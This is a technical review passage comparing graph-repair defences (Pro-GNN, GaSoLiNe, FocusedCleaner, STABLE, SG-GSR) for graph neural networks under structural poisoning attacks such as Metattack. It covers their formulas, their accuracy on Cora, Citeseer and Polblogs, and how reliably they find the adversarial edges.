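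Zhou and colleagues found Pro-GNN the slowest of the methods they timed on Cora, at 190 times the running time of a GCN. *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) introduced another low-rank defence and reported that it ran 560 times faster than Pro-GNN on Cora, 500 times faster on Citeseer and 150 times faster on Polblogs, with better accuracy under Metattack at 25%. The paper attributes Pro-GNN's slowness mainly to optimising the nuclear norm in every iteration. The number of rounds also adds to the running time. *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks through p-Laplacian* (2024) describes a two-stage defence that cleans the graph in 200 epochs under Nettack, where joint Pro-GNN takes 1,000.

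Some methods that need much less computation now do well on the same benchmark. Ai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, first trained a GCN on node features alone and then fine-tuned it on the poisoned graph, typically for three to five epochs. On Cora with a perturbation rate of 20%, this raised accuracy from 64.2% to 79.4% without editing the graph. The method trained at 1.8 epochs per millisecond, about the same speed as an ordinary GCN, compared with 0.21 for Pro-GNN.

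Pro-GNN can need too much memory to run on larger graphs. Li and colleagues ran out of memory on Pubmed using Nvidia 3090 and A100 cards. That limit depends on the hardware and the code, since Jin and colleagues had published Pubmed results in 2020 and Zhou and colleagues also obtained one, 79.4% on the clean graph. But Zhou and colleagues could not finish a run on Questions, a graph of 48,921 nodes, within their memory and a 24-hour time limit. A single copy of $S$ for that graph would take nearly ten gigabytes.

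## GaSoLiNe and FocusedCleaner: choosing edits by their effect on held-out labels

In Pro-GNN, the classifier influences the graph only through the loss on the training labels. Those labels are weak evidence about the graph, because a trained network tends to fit them even when the graph is bad. In *Gradient Scarcity with Bilevel Optimization for Graph Learning*, Ghanem, Vaiter and Keriven (2023) trained a network on Cora that classified all its training nodes correctly but only 77.4% of a second set of labelled nodes. A misleading edge is more likely to cause a visible error in the second set than in the first.

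*Graph Sanitation with Application to Node Classification* (Xu, Du and Tong, 2021) introduces GaSoLiNe, a method that uses such held-out nodes to repair a graph. It trains a classifier on some of the labelled nodes, estimates how each possible edit to the graph would change the loss on the others, makes the edits expected to reduce that loss most, and retrains. Unlike Pro-GNN, it doesn't penalize a graph for lacking the properties expected of a clean one. FocusedCleaner, a later system, also judges edits by their effect on held-out labels, but searches specifically for adversarial edges.

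### Repair as bilevel optimisation

Let $A$ be the graph that the defender received and $A'$ an edited version of it. GaSoLiNe tries to solve

$$\min_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}\big(\theta^*(A'),A'\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(A')=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}(\theta,A'),$$

where $A'$ may differ from $A$ by at most $B$ edits. The right-hand part is ordinary training on the edited graph. The left-hand part measures how well the resulting classifier does on the held-out nodes. This is Metattack's problem with the aim reversed, and it is just as expensive to solve exactly.

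A gradient gives an estimate for every pair of nodes at once. It has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}}{dA_{ij}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}}{\partial A_{ij}}+\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial A_{ij}}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}.$$

The first part of the gradient measures how the predictions would change if slightly more information flowed between nodes $i$ and $j$ while the classifier's weights stayed fixed. The second part accounts for training, since a different graph would have led to different weights. Metattack computes the second part by backpropagating through the whole training run. GaSoLiNe omits the second part to save time and memory, which makes its gradient a first-order approximation. It computes the first part at each of the last few training iterations and adds up the results.

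One group of held-out nodes might be unrepresentative, so Xu and colleagues divide the labelled nodes into $K$ folds. Each fold is the held-out set once, while a classifier trains on the rest, and the gradients from all the folds are added together:

$$\nabla_A=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{t=P}^{T}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}^{(k)}_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_k^{t},A)}{\partial A}.$$

They used eight folds and 200 training iterations ($T=200$), and started summing gradients at iteration 196 ($P=196$), when the classifier had more or less converged.

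Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, estimated both parts for edits to Cora and found that they were similar in size and only weakly correlated. A score based on the first part alone can therefore be badly wrong about an edit. The second part matters especially under Metattack, which does nearly all of its damage through the weights. GaSoLiNe partly compensates for leaving it out by retraining, because the next round's gradients come from weights that have adapted to the edits made so far.

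### From gradients to edits

A positive gradient means that strengthening a link would raise the held-out loss, and a negative one means that it would lower it. But an existing edge can only be removed and a missing one can only be added. GaSoLiNe combines the two facts in a score for each pair,

$$S=(-\nabla_A)\circ(1-2A),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. ($S$ stood for Pro-GNN's edge weights earlier; here it is a table of scores.) The factor $1-2A$ equals $-1$ for an existing edge and $+1$ for a missing one. Three pairs show how it works:

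| Pair | Gradient | $1-2A$ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing edge | +0.3 | −1 | 0.3 | Remove |
| Missing edge | −0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | Add |
| Existing edge | −0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | Keep |

The edge in the first row hurts the held-out predictions, so removing it should help. Adding the missing edge in the second row would help. The edge in the third row is already useful. Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack scores flips the same way, but uses the gradient of the attacker's loss.

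GaSoLiNe ranks all pairs together and flips those with the highest scores, so additions and removals share one budget, with no part reserved for removals. If the budget allowed only one edit in the example, GaSoLiNe would add the missing edge and leave the harmful one in place.

Xu and colleagues set the budget at 10% of the number of edges and use it in ten equal steps. On Cora's largest component, this means roughly 500 edits in batches of about 50, with eight new classifiers trained before each batch. Smaller batches are safer because the gradient only approximates the effect of small changes to the current graph, and edits made together can interact. Heo and colleagues include both parts of the gradient in their estimate, but it still became less accurate as they inserted more edges at once. At 100 insertions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.84. Xu and colleagues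 found that classification accuracy on a poisoned Cora graph rose with the number of steps, but hardly at all beyond 20.

A continuous version changes every edge weight a little, in proportion to its gradient, instead of flipping whole edges. Another version edits the nodes' features, alone or together with the edges.

### GaSoLiNe's accuracy

The main experiments use APPNP, a graph neural network that predicts each node's class from its own features, then spreads the predictions along the edges. The table shows its percentage accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. For a fair comparison, Xu and colleagues also trained APPNP on the graphs cleaned by GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD.

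| Graph | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GaSoLiNe, edges | GaSoLiNe, edges and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.0 | 65.4 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| Citeseer | 49.4 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Polblogs | 58.4 | – | 79.1 | 65.0 | 64.7 |

Editing the edges raised accuracy by 20 points on Cora and 14 on Citeseer. GaSoLiNe could make at most half as many changes as the attacker, so it could not have undone the whole attack. But the results look less impressive next to those of simpler methods. On Cora, GCN-Jaccard did almost as well, and in the experiments of Jin and colleagues, the network that ignores the graph scored 62.1% on Cora and 63.8% on Citeseer. The two sets of experiments are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that under this attack, using GaSoLiNe's graph was only a little better than ignoring the graph.

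Whole edits worked much better than small adjustments. On the same poisoned Cora graph, the continuous version reached only 57.3%.

On Polblogs, GaSoLiNe finished 14 points behind GCN-SVD. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the blogs having no features and to the clean network being close to low rank, which suits GCN-SVD. They also have a version of GaSoLiNe that exploits this structure by writing the whole correction to the adjacency matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $UV^{\top}$, and adjusting those by gradient descent. This version scored 89.9% on Polblogs, compared with 64.8% for the ordinary continuous version, while on Cora and Citeseer it was about equal or slightly worse. So the held-out labels on Polblogs contained enough information for a good repair, but GaSoLiNe failed to use it when it could change each entry separately. The low-rank version also uses less memory, because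 its memory use grows with the number of nodes and edges instead of the number of node pairs.

GaSoLiNe also improves graphs that nobody has attacked. On the original Citeseer graph, edge edits raised the accuracy of a GCN from 72.2% to 74.7% and that of APPNP from 71.8% to 75.4%, in each case with the same type of network guiding the edits. APPNP did slightly better, at 75.6%, when a different network, a simplified GCN without the ReLU step, guided the edits. Because the graph had not been attacked, these gains come entirely from making it more useful for classification. Heo and colleagues got smaller gains by editing clean graphs to lower the held-out loss, with accuracy rising from 81.0% to 82.1% on Cora and from 69.3% to 69.6% on Citeseer. When they instead used their estimates to choose edits that would raise the loss, changing 5% of Cora's edges lowered accuracy to 78.4%.

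The largest gains came from combining GaSoLiNe with other defences. With 25% of the edges changed by Metattack, Xu and colleagues applied GCN-SVD's low-rank filter, used GaSoLiNe to edit the edges and features, and then trained APPNP. Accuracy on Cora rose to 79.7%, compared with 60.1% for the filter alone and 68.8% for GaSoLiNe alone. On Polblogs it rose from 77.3% to 89.2%. On Citeseer it reached 76.5%, almost five points more than APPNP scored on the clean graph, so the gain cannot come entirely from undoing the attack. Running GaSoLiNe before two other networks, GAT and RGCN, added between 7 and 23 points. GAT learns how much weight to give each of a node's neighbours, and RGCN gives less weight to nodes whose descriptions are uncertain.

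### Does it find the attacker's edges?

In a case study, Xu and colleagues attacked a graph, calculated GaSoLiNe's scores for it, and compared the average score of three groups: entries that the attacker had changed, clean edges, and pairs that were unlinked both before and after the attack. The attacker's entries had the highest average under Metattack, Nettack and random changes. They concluded that GaSoLiNe tends to edit poisoned entries and partly recovers the clean graph.

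The averages don't support the second claim, because GaSoLiNe edits the pairs with the most extreme scores and the groups differ enormously in size. If one in ten thousand of Cora's three million unlinked pairs had a very high score, those 300 pairs would be enough to use up more than half of the budget but would barely change the group's average.

*FocusedCleaner* (Zhu, Tong and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the edits directly by comparing the edges a defence deletes with those the attacker added. Its effective sanitation ratio is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. The ratio is 100% if the defence deletes exactly the adversarial edges and 0% if it deletes none of them. On a Cora graph poisoned by Metattack, GaSoLiNe scored 0% because it used its budget to add edges. A GCN trained on the resulting graph reached 62.3% accuracy.

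Zhu and colleagues then ran GaSoLiNe with additions forbidden. The ratio rose to 27.7% and the GCN's accuracy to 74.1%. If a defence deletes as many edges as the attacker added, a ratio of 27.7% means it found about 43% of the added edges. The gradients were thus quite good for ranking existing edges, although using them had identified no adversarial edges when additions were allowed. Forbidding additions shrinks the search from three million pairs to a few thousand and does little harm under this attack. In one poisoned Cora graph the team examined, 495 of Metattack's 506 changes were insertions.

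The preference for additions probably arises because adding a link is an easy way to correct a held-out node. Suppose the classifier wrongly assigns a held-out theory paper to neural networks. The classifier will place some of the thousands of papers it could be linked to firmly in theory, and a link to one of these lowers the loss at once. Removing a false link may help less, particularly if the paper has several false links. But the new link mostly helps that one paper, whose class the defender already knew.

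### FocusedCleaner

Zhu and colleagues want to recover the clean graph as well as train a better classifier. They point out that in a network of shoppers and products, an adversarial edge may be a fake review, and finding it can help trace the account behind it. Their formal problem statement allows a defence to add edges as well as delete them, but their algorithm only deletes them.

FocusedCleaner runs Metattack's procedure in reverse. It trains a simplified GCN like the attacker's, deletes the edge that seems most harmful, and retrains before choosing the next. The "focus" is a detector that picks out victim nodes, meaning nodes whose links the attacker seems to have changed. One round has four steps:

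1. Train the simplified GCN on the training labels.
2. Use its outputs to divide the nodes into suspected victims and normal nodes.
3. Compute the gradient of the repair loss for every edge that touches at least one suspected victim.
4. Delete the edge whose weight does the most to raise the loss.

On Cora, using the full budget of 10% of the edges takes more than 500 rounds. The detector is supposed to improve over these rounds, since each deletion should leave a cleaner graph for the next round of training.

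FocusedCleaner uses one of two detectors. The first, ClassDiv, assumes that an attack makes a node differ from its neighbours. It uses the GCN's class probabilities to calculate how far each node is from its neighbours on average, how far those neighbours are from one another, and a third measure of divergence. It calculates the same three measures from a compressed version of the node features, which gives six numbers per node. ClassDiv then uses a small neural network to fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to these numbers, and gives high scores to nodes with unusual values. By default, the 40% of nodes with the highest scores are suspects at the start. The threshold then follows the scores with a delay, so fewer nodes exceed it if the scores fall as the graph gets cleaner.

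LinkPred, the second detector, trains a small network to predict which nodes are linked. It treats any edge with a low predicted probability as suspicious, along with the nodes at its ends.

The detectors also change what FocusedCleaner tries to minimise. Its loss covers only normal nodes, because errors on the victims might give misleading gradients. It has three terms:

$$\Big(1-\frac{t}{B}\Big)\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{val}}+\frac{t}{B}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pseudo}}+\eta\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X).$$

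The first is the loss on held-out labels, the second is the loss on unlabelled nodes with the classifier's own predictions as pseudo-labels, and the last is Pro-GNN's feature smoothness term. At step $t=0$, only true labels count. Halfway through the budget $B$, true labels and pseudo-labels have equal weight, and by the end true labels have none. The reasoning is that pseudo-labels are unreliable while the graph is badly poisoned and become more useful as it improves.

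### FocusedCleaner's results

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on the same three graphs, using 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. The defence always deleted about 10% of the edges, whatever the size of the attack. The table shows the percentage accuracy of FocusedCleaner with ClassDiv on Cora under Metattack. The last column is the effective sanitation ratio.

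| Perturbation rate | GCN | Pro-GNN | GaSoLiNe, deletions only | FocusedCleaner | Ratio for FocusedCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71.1 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 61.4 | 72.2 | 74.1 | 81.1 | 55.2 |
| 15% | 52.8 | 65.6 | 66.2 | 76.0 | 52.3 |
| 20% | 42.8 | 61.9 | 58.2 | 71.9 | 46.4 |
| 25% | 35.0 | 58.8 | 51.5 | 66.0 | 39.7 |

These are large improvements, and this version of the attack was harsher than the one in the Pro-GNN experiments, where the GCN still scored 47.5% at a rate of 25%. At that rate, FocusedCleaner is the only defence in the table that beats the 62.1% scored by Jin and colleagues' network without a graph. The results on Citeseer are similar. On Polblogs, FocusedCleaner scored 88.0% at a rate of 10%, compared with 71.9% for the GCN, but its lead over the deletion-only version of GaSoLiNe almost disappeared at 25%.

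The ratio in the last column is lowest for the mildest attack because the budget is fixed. At a rate of 5%, Metattack adds about 250 edges and FocusedCleaner deletes more than 500. A ratio of 36.0% then implies that FocusedCleaner found around 200 of the false edges, about four in five, and deleted over 300 clean ones. Most of its deletions were wrong, yet accuracy returned to the level a GCN usually reaches on clean Cora. At a rate of 25%, the budget covers only about half of the false edges, and by the same calculation at least 85% of the deletions were correct. The lower accuracy at this rate comes mainly from the false edges that remained when the budget ran out.

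Zhu and colleagues suggest that recovering the clean graph may restore accuracy better than learning a new one. The figures at 5% suggest, more narrowly, that removing most of the false edges was enough and that losing a few hundred genuine ones did little harm. An investigator who used the same removals to identify false edges would be wrong three times out of five. The best budget depends on the size of the attack, which a defender usually doesn't know. With a large enough budget, FocusedCleaner found over 80% of the false edges at every attack rate, but it also removed more genuine ones.

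The second attack, MinMax, lets edges take fractional values while it optimises them, then samples whole edges from the result. Against MinMax on Cora at a rate of 25%, FocusedCleaner scored 75.7% with ClassDiv and 77.4% with LinkPred, while the GCN scored 58.6%. On Citeseer at the same rate, FocusedCleaner scored 69.3%, below the 71.1% scored by SimPGCN, a network that adds links between nodes with similar features.

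Like GaSoLiNe, FocusedCleaner combines well with more robust classifiers. ElasticGNN, a network that limits the influence of abrupt differences between neighbours, scored 47.3% on Cora with 25% of the edges changed. It scored 71.2% after FocusedCleaner cleaned the graph, five points more than an ordinary GCN on the same cleaned graph.

Removing individual components shows that several of them contribute to the effective sanitation ratio, reported here at a rate of 10%. LinkPred alone, without gradients, scored 12.7%, while the full system with LinkPred scored 44.4%. With ClassDiv, ignoring the pseudo-labels lowered the ratio from 55.2% to 49.9%, and including the suspected victims in the loss lowered it to 46.9%. The most interesting comparison is missing: a version that can delete any edge but is otherwise unchanged. FocusedCleaner found many more false edges than the deletion-only version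 of GaSoLiNe, but the two also differ in their loss and in how often they retrain, so the narrower search may explain only part of the gap.

### Few labels and many possible edits

A structural attack doesn't change held-out labels, but they are scarce. With a fifth of the nodes labelled, Cora's largest component has about 500 labels for choosing among three million node pairs. Some edits will lower the held-out loss by coincidence, or by correcting one particular node, without improving predictions for nodes whose classes are unknown, so the graph itself overfits the held-out labels.

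Ghanem and colleagues found overfitting to the held-out labels when they learned weights for Cora's existing edges by bilevel optimisation, starting from random values. Accuracy on the held-out nodes that guided the weights rose from 77.4% to 94.9%, while accuracy on the test nodes fell from 77.0% to 76.2%. Held-out accuracy was therefore a misleading measure of the repair. Adding a penalty on nodes with little total edge weight raised test accuracy to 80.3% and left held-out accuracy almost unchanged.

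Part of the trouble in that experiment was that many edges received no gradient, so they kept their random starting weights. Ghanem and colleagues proved that in a $k$-layer network that adds up neighbours' features without dividing by degree, the gradient is exactly zero for any edge whose ends are both at least $k$ steps from every labelled node. In GaSoLiNe such edges would keep their original state, which is less harmful, but the method could not detect an adversarial edge far from any label.

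How many edges this affects depends on the share of labelled nodes. In a two-layer network, an edge gets a gradient only if one of its ends has a label or a labelled neighbour. If each end has four neighbours, including the other end, that makes eight nodes. With a fifth of the nodes labelled at random, the chance that at least one of the eight has a label is 83%. With the 140 training labels of Kipf and Welling's original split, it would be about 35%. APPNP spreads information over more steps than a two-layer GCN, so more edges get a gradient, though the influence weakens with distance.

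Ghanem and colleagues gave the method more edges to adjust by allowing weights on all pairs of nodes within six steps of each other in an artificial graph. This brought many more edges within reach of a label, but test accuracy fell, probably because there were more weights to overfit. The result supports Zhu and colleagues' decision to consider only deletions.

General work on bilevel optimisation describes the same risk. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that when stochastic gradient descent adjusts the outer variables, the expected gap between held-out and test loss is at most of the order of $T^{\kappa}/m$. Here $T$ is the number of outer updates, $m$ is the number of held-out examples, and $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the possible gap grows with more updates and shrinks with more labels.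 In the experiments of *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), test error likewise began to rise after about 3,000 outer updates. These results concern continuous settings, not graphs, so they give no guarantee for a method that flips edges, but they suggest keeping the number of updates small, and GaSoLiNe makes only ten.

GaSoLiNe's other protection is its use of folds. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of such a gradient into a bias, which comes from approximations like GaSoLiNe's, and a variance, which comes from the choice of training and held-out data. Averaging over several splits reduces the variance but not the bias, and it adds no new labels. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on clean Cora improved with the number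 of folds up to six, then leveled off. On a poisoned Cora graph, test accuracy kept rising as they increased the edit budget, so overfitting had not yet outweighed the benefits of more edits.

FocusedCleaner instead uses more evidence to choose edits. Pseudo-labels bring in the 80% of nodes that have no true label, and the smoothness term gives a gradient even to edges far from any label. The pseudo-labels also reintroduce some of the circularity of alternating repair. Shifting gradually from true labels to pseudo-labels limits this risk only if the early deletions succeed. The early deletions did succeed in the ablations, and pseudo-labels improved the ratio by two to five points at every attack rate.

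The results on Polblogs show what can happen without such protections. After MinMax had changed 5% of the edges, a GCN with no defence still scored 89.0%. It scored only 71.4% on the graph edited by the deletion-only version of GaSoLiNe, so the repair did far more damage than the attack. FocusedCleaner scored 90.9% with ClassDiv. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the failure, but overfitting is a plausible cause. Polblogs has 16,714 edges and no features, and GaSoLiNe had only 122 held-out labels, a tenth of the nodes, to guide more than 1,600 deletions.

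## SG-GSR: keeping only trusted edges, then adding new ones

In one poisoned Cora graph, GaSoLiNe used its budget to add edges and found none of the adversarial ones. FocusedCleaner avoids this problem by never adding edges. STABLE and SG-GSR both delete and add many edges. Each first sets aside suspicious-looking edges, then learns from the cleaner remainder how to treat the whole graph. STABLE finishes editing before it trains a classifier. SG-GSR also deletes edges in advance, but it uses the classifier's current predictions to choose new edges in every epoch (one training pass over the graph).

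### STABLE: scoring edges without labels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Representations Make A Stronger Defender*, started from weaknesses in the two usual ways of scoring edges. Feature similarity is too crude when little is wrong with the graph, and similarity between the classifier's own node representations is unreliable when a lot is wrong. GNNGuard, which they treat as a defence based on feature similarity, scored only 78.5% on clean Cora, against 83.6% for a GCN, though it still reached 72.0% after Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. GRCN, which weights edges by the similarity of the classifier's representations, scored 86.1% on the clean graph but only 65.3% on the poisoned one.

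STABLE therefore learns a third kind of description, which uses both words and links but no class labels. The reasoning is that Metattack chooses its changes to spoil classification, so a training task that doesn't involve classes should suffer less. The method has six steps:

1. Delete every edge whose two papers have a Jaccard similarity below a threshold, 0.03 on Cora.
2. Make two copies of this pruned graph, and restore a small random share of the deleted edges in each.
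3. Train a one-layer GCN to produce node descriptions that match the average description of each copy, and that a small second network can tell apart from descriptions computed after shuffling the features among the nodes.
4. Return to the poisoned graph and delete every edge whose ends have dissimilar descriptions.
5. Link each node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar descriptions.
6. Train a modified GCN on the result.

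Step 3 is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Many of the edges restored in step 2 are adversarial, so the two copies resemble lightly attacked versions of the pruned graph. Training on them makes the descriptions less sensitive to such attacks.

Step 1 deletes many clean edges along with the adversarial ones. On Cora at a perturbation rate of 20%, it removed 1,705 edges, of which 691 were adversarial and 1,014 clean. Li and colleagues point out that 259 of the clean edges joined papers of different classes, so more than half of the deletions helped classification. Still, step 1 removed a fifth of Cora's genuine citations. Most of this damage is temporary because step 4 starts again from the poisoned graph. The final deletions were more accurate. On a poisoned Cora graph, 601 of 1,035 deleted edges were adversarial, or 58%, compared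 with 44% for GCN-Jaccard and 45% for GNNGuard when both were tuned to delete about as many edges.

STABLE adds far more edges than it deletes. On Cora, the best value of $k$ was 1 for the clean graph, 7 at perturbation rates from 10% to 35%, and 13 at 50%. With $k=7$, step 5 creates about 17,400 one-way links. At a rate of 20%, the poisoned graph has about 6,000 edges, or 12,000 one-way links, so the additions can outnumber the links the defender started with. The final graph is therefore far from a restoration of the original, but the additions help the classifier. At a rate of 20%, every value of $k$ that Li and colleagues tried worked better than adding nothing, and the benefit grew as the attack got stronger. They suggest that the new neighbours dilute the influence of the remaining adversarial edges.

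STABLE reached 77.8% on Cora at a rate of 20%, compared with 73.1% for GCN-Jaccard, 64.4% for Pro-GNN and 60.3% for a GCN. Much of the gain over the GCN may come from STABLE's modified GCN rather than from editing the graph. An ordinary GCN divides by degree, so neighbours with few links count for more, and Metattack tends to target those nodes. In nearly half of the adversarial edges on Cora, the degrees of the two ends added up to less than five. STABLE's modified GCN can reverse the weighting, so that well-connected neighbours count for more, and it also gives extra weight to each node's own description. With no edits to the graph, the modified GCN raised accuracy from 60.3% to 69.6%, more than half of STABLE's total gain.

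The learned descriptions are another possible source of the gain, since STABLE gives them to its classifier in place of the raw word features. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Structure Learning for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) that linking nodes with similar descriptions adds no information about their classes beyond what the descriptions already contain. If the descriptions separate the classes well enough to suggest good links, a classifier could use them directly. When Zheng and colleagues removed the graph-editing step from eight systems, accuracy did not change significantly. Their experiments measured ordinary accuracy, but a poisoned graph gives another reason to edit, because its false edges do harm. Li and colleagues did not test their descriptions in a classifier that ignores the graph, so it is unclear how much the edits contribute.

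### SG-GSR: training on a trusted subgraph

SG-GSR, short for self-guided graph structure refinement, comes from In, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement*. It builds on SuperGAT, a graph attention network. Where a GCN sets the weight of each link from the degrees, an attention network computes it from the descriptions of the two nodes. For nodes $i$ and $j$ with descriptions $h_i$ and $h_j$, SuperGAT's score is

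$$e_{ij}=\frac{(Wh_i)^{\top}(Wh_j)}{\sqrt{F}},$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $F$ is the length of the vectors $Wh_i$ and $Wh_j$. A softmax over each node's neighbours, and the node itself, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

SuperGAT trains these scores on a second task alongside classification, which is to tell linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones. The loss for this task is

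$$\mathcal{L}_{E}=-\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\log\sigma(e_{ij})-\frac{1}{|E^-|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E^-}\log\big(1-\sigma(e_{ij})\big).$$

Here $E$ is the set of edges, $E^-$ is a random sample of unlinked pairs, and $\sigma$ maps a score to a value between 0 and 1. On a clean graph, the loss trains the network to give high scores to plausible edges, but on a poisoned graph $E$ also contains the adversarial edges, so the network learns to give them high scores too. SuperGAT's accuracy on Cora fell from 85.4% to 62.6% when Metattack changed 25% of the edges.

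SG-GSR keeps the network and the loss but trains on a subgraph that contains only trusted edges. To select them, it gives every edge two scores:

- **Feature similarity** is the cosine similarity of the two nodes' feature vectors.
- **Structural proximity** is the cosine similarity of two vectors from node2vec, a method that takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that appear close together on them. A citation inside a tightly linked field scores high, and a lone link between distant fields scores low.

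SG-GSR selects the top share $\lambda_{fs}$ of the edges by feature similarity and the top share $\lambda_{sp}$ by structural proximity. The trusted subgraph contains only the edges that pass both tests. In a graph with ten edges and both shares set to 0.7, seven edges would pass each test, and between four and seven would pass both.

The intersection is meant to protect against an attacker who tampers with features as well as edges. When In and colleagues added random noise to the features, the half of Cora's edges with the most similar features fell from 96% clean to 88%. Node2vec does not use features, so the noise does not affect its scores. It learns from the poisoned graph, but keeping only edges with high proximity still made the subgraph cleaner.

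In most of the experiments with Metattack, however, only one of the two tests had any effect. In and colleagues tuned the share of edges that each test keeps for each graph and kind of attack. For Cora and Citeseer under Metattack, they kept the top half of edges by feature similarity and set $\lambda_{sp}$ to 1, which lets every edge pass the proximity test. They also set $\lambda_{sp}$ to 1 for these two graphs when the features were noisy too. Under Metattack alone, only the proximity test removed edges on Polblogs, which has no features, and on Amazon, a graph of products that people buy together. Both tests removed edges on Amazon when its features were noisy too, and on Pubmed under Metattack alone. On Pubmed, dropping the proximity test lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 87.2%, and dropping the feature test lowered it to 83.8%. Having two tests to choose from seems to matter more than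 keeping only the edges that pass both.

### How many clean edges a strict filter loses

After a 25% attack, Cora's largest component has about 6,300 edges, of which a fifth are adversarial. When In and colleagues kept 40% of the edges, about 95% of those were clean. Nearly all of Metattack's changes on Cora are insertions, so it is possible to estimate what happened to the rest:

| | Kept | Removed |
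|---|---|---|
| Clean edges | 2,400 | 2,660 |
| Adversarial edges | 130 | 1,140 |

The filter removes nine out of ten adversarial edges, but it also removes more than half of the genuine citations, which make up about 70% of its removals. An investigator could therefore put some trust in the edges it keeps, but couldn't assume that a removed edge is adversarial.

These wrong removals hurt the classifier because they leave nodes with fewer neighbours to average over and leave fewer clean examples for learning the edge scores. In and colleagues found that accuracy on the subgraph stayed well below accuracy on the clean graph, even though the subgraph contained few adversarial edges. Loosening the filter restores clean edges but also adversarial ones. The main experiments on Cora keep half of the edges. Of those, 96% are clean, but the filter still removes about 2,000 clean edges.

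Still, losing clean edges does far less harm than keeping adversarial ones. In another experiment, In and colleagues trained GCNs on three versions of Cora and tested each on the original, unattacked graph. The GCN trained on the original graph scored 83.8%, compared with 81.5% for one trained on an extracted subgraph and 43.2% for one trained on the attacked graph. This agrees with Zügner and Günnemann's finding that poisoning does nearly all its damage through the classifier's weights. A network that never trains on most of the adversarial edges avoids most of that damage, even if it misses many useful edges.

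In and colleagues measured a similar loss of clean edges in STABLE and write that STABLE does nothing about it. This is true while STABLE learns its descriptions, but its final graph can recover deleted edges and gains several new edges per node.

### Choosing replacement edges

To make up for the lost edges, SG-GSR adds new ones to the trusted subgraph between nodes that probably belong to the same class. Comparing the predictions for all three million pairs of nodes in Cora every epoch would be slow, so SG-GSR prepares two lists of candidate edges before training. One links each node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar features, and the other to the $k$ nodes with the closest node2vec vectors. For Cora, $k$ is 5, so the two lists together contain at most 25,000 pairs, less than 1% of the total.

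In every epoch, SG-GSR ranks the candidates by how well the classifier's current predictions for the two nodes agree. Let $P_i$ be the list of class probabilities that the classifier assigns to node $i$. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{ij}=\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,M_{ij})+\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,M_{ij}),\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{P_i+P_j}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_c P_c\log(P_c/M_c)$ measures how far the probabilities $P$ are from the probabilities $M$. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical, and with natural logarithms it is at most 0.69.

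Suppose there are two classes, neural networks and theory, and the classifier gives paper A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Papers B and C are both on A's candidate lists, with probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). For A and B, the average is (0.85, 0.15), the two KL terms are 0.011 and 0.009, and the divergence is 0.010. For A and C, the average is (0.55, 0.45), the terms are 0.293 and 0.258, and the divergence is 0.275. SG-GSR would therefore link A to B before linking A to C.

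The measure scores how closely two predictions agree, regardless of how confident they are. If the classifier gives both papers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, their divergence is zero, so they rank above the pair A and B even though the classifier can't tell which class either paper belongs to. The candidate lists limit the damage because they contain only pairs that are among the closest in vocabulary or position. They also partly protect against the classifier's confident errors, which would otherwise feed back into the graph through its pseudo-labels.

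SG-GSR adds the pairs in each list that have the smallest divergence. The number added from each list is a fixed share of the size of the trusted subgraph. For Cora under Metattack, In and colleagues set that share to 0.9, so the network may train on up to 1.8 added edges for every trusted one, minus any overlap. Like STABLE's final graph, SG-GSR's training graph can consist mostly of edges the defence chose itself.

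### What repeats and what runs once

The work is divided as follows:

| Stage | Steps |
|---|---|
| Once, before training | Run node2vec; score all existing edges; extract the trusted subgraph; prepare the two candidate lists |
| In every epoch | Rank the candidates by the current predictions; add the best ones to the trusted subgraph; compute the node descriptions; update the network's weights |
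| Once, after training | Compute attention weights for the edges of the attacked graph and classify the nodes |

SG-GSR is thus only partly a case of alternating repair. The classifier influences which edges are added, and these can change from one epoch to the next, but it never revises the deletions. An edge that the filter wrongly removed can return during training only if it is on a candidate list and is selected using the classifier's predictions.

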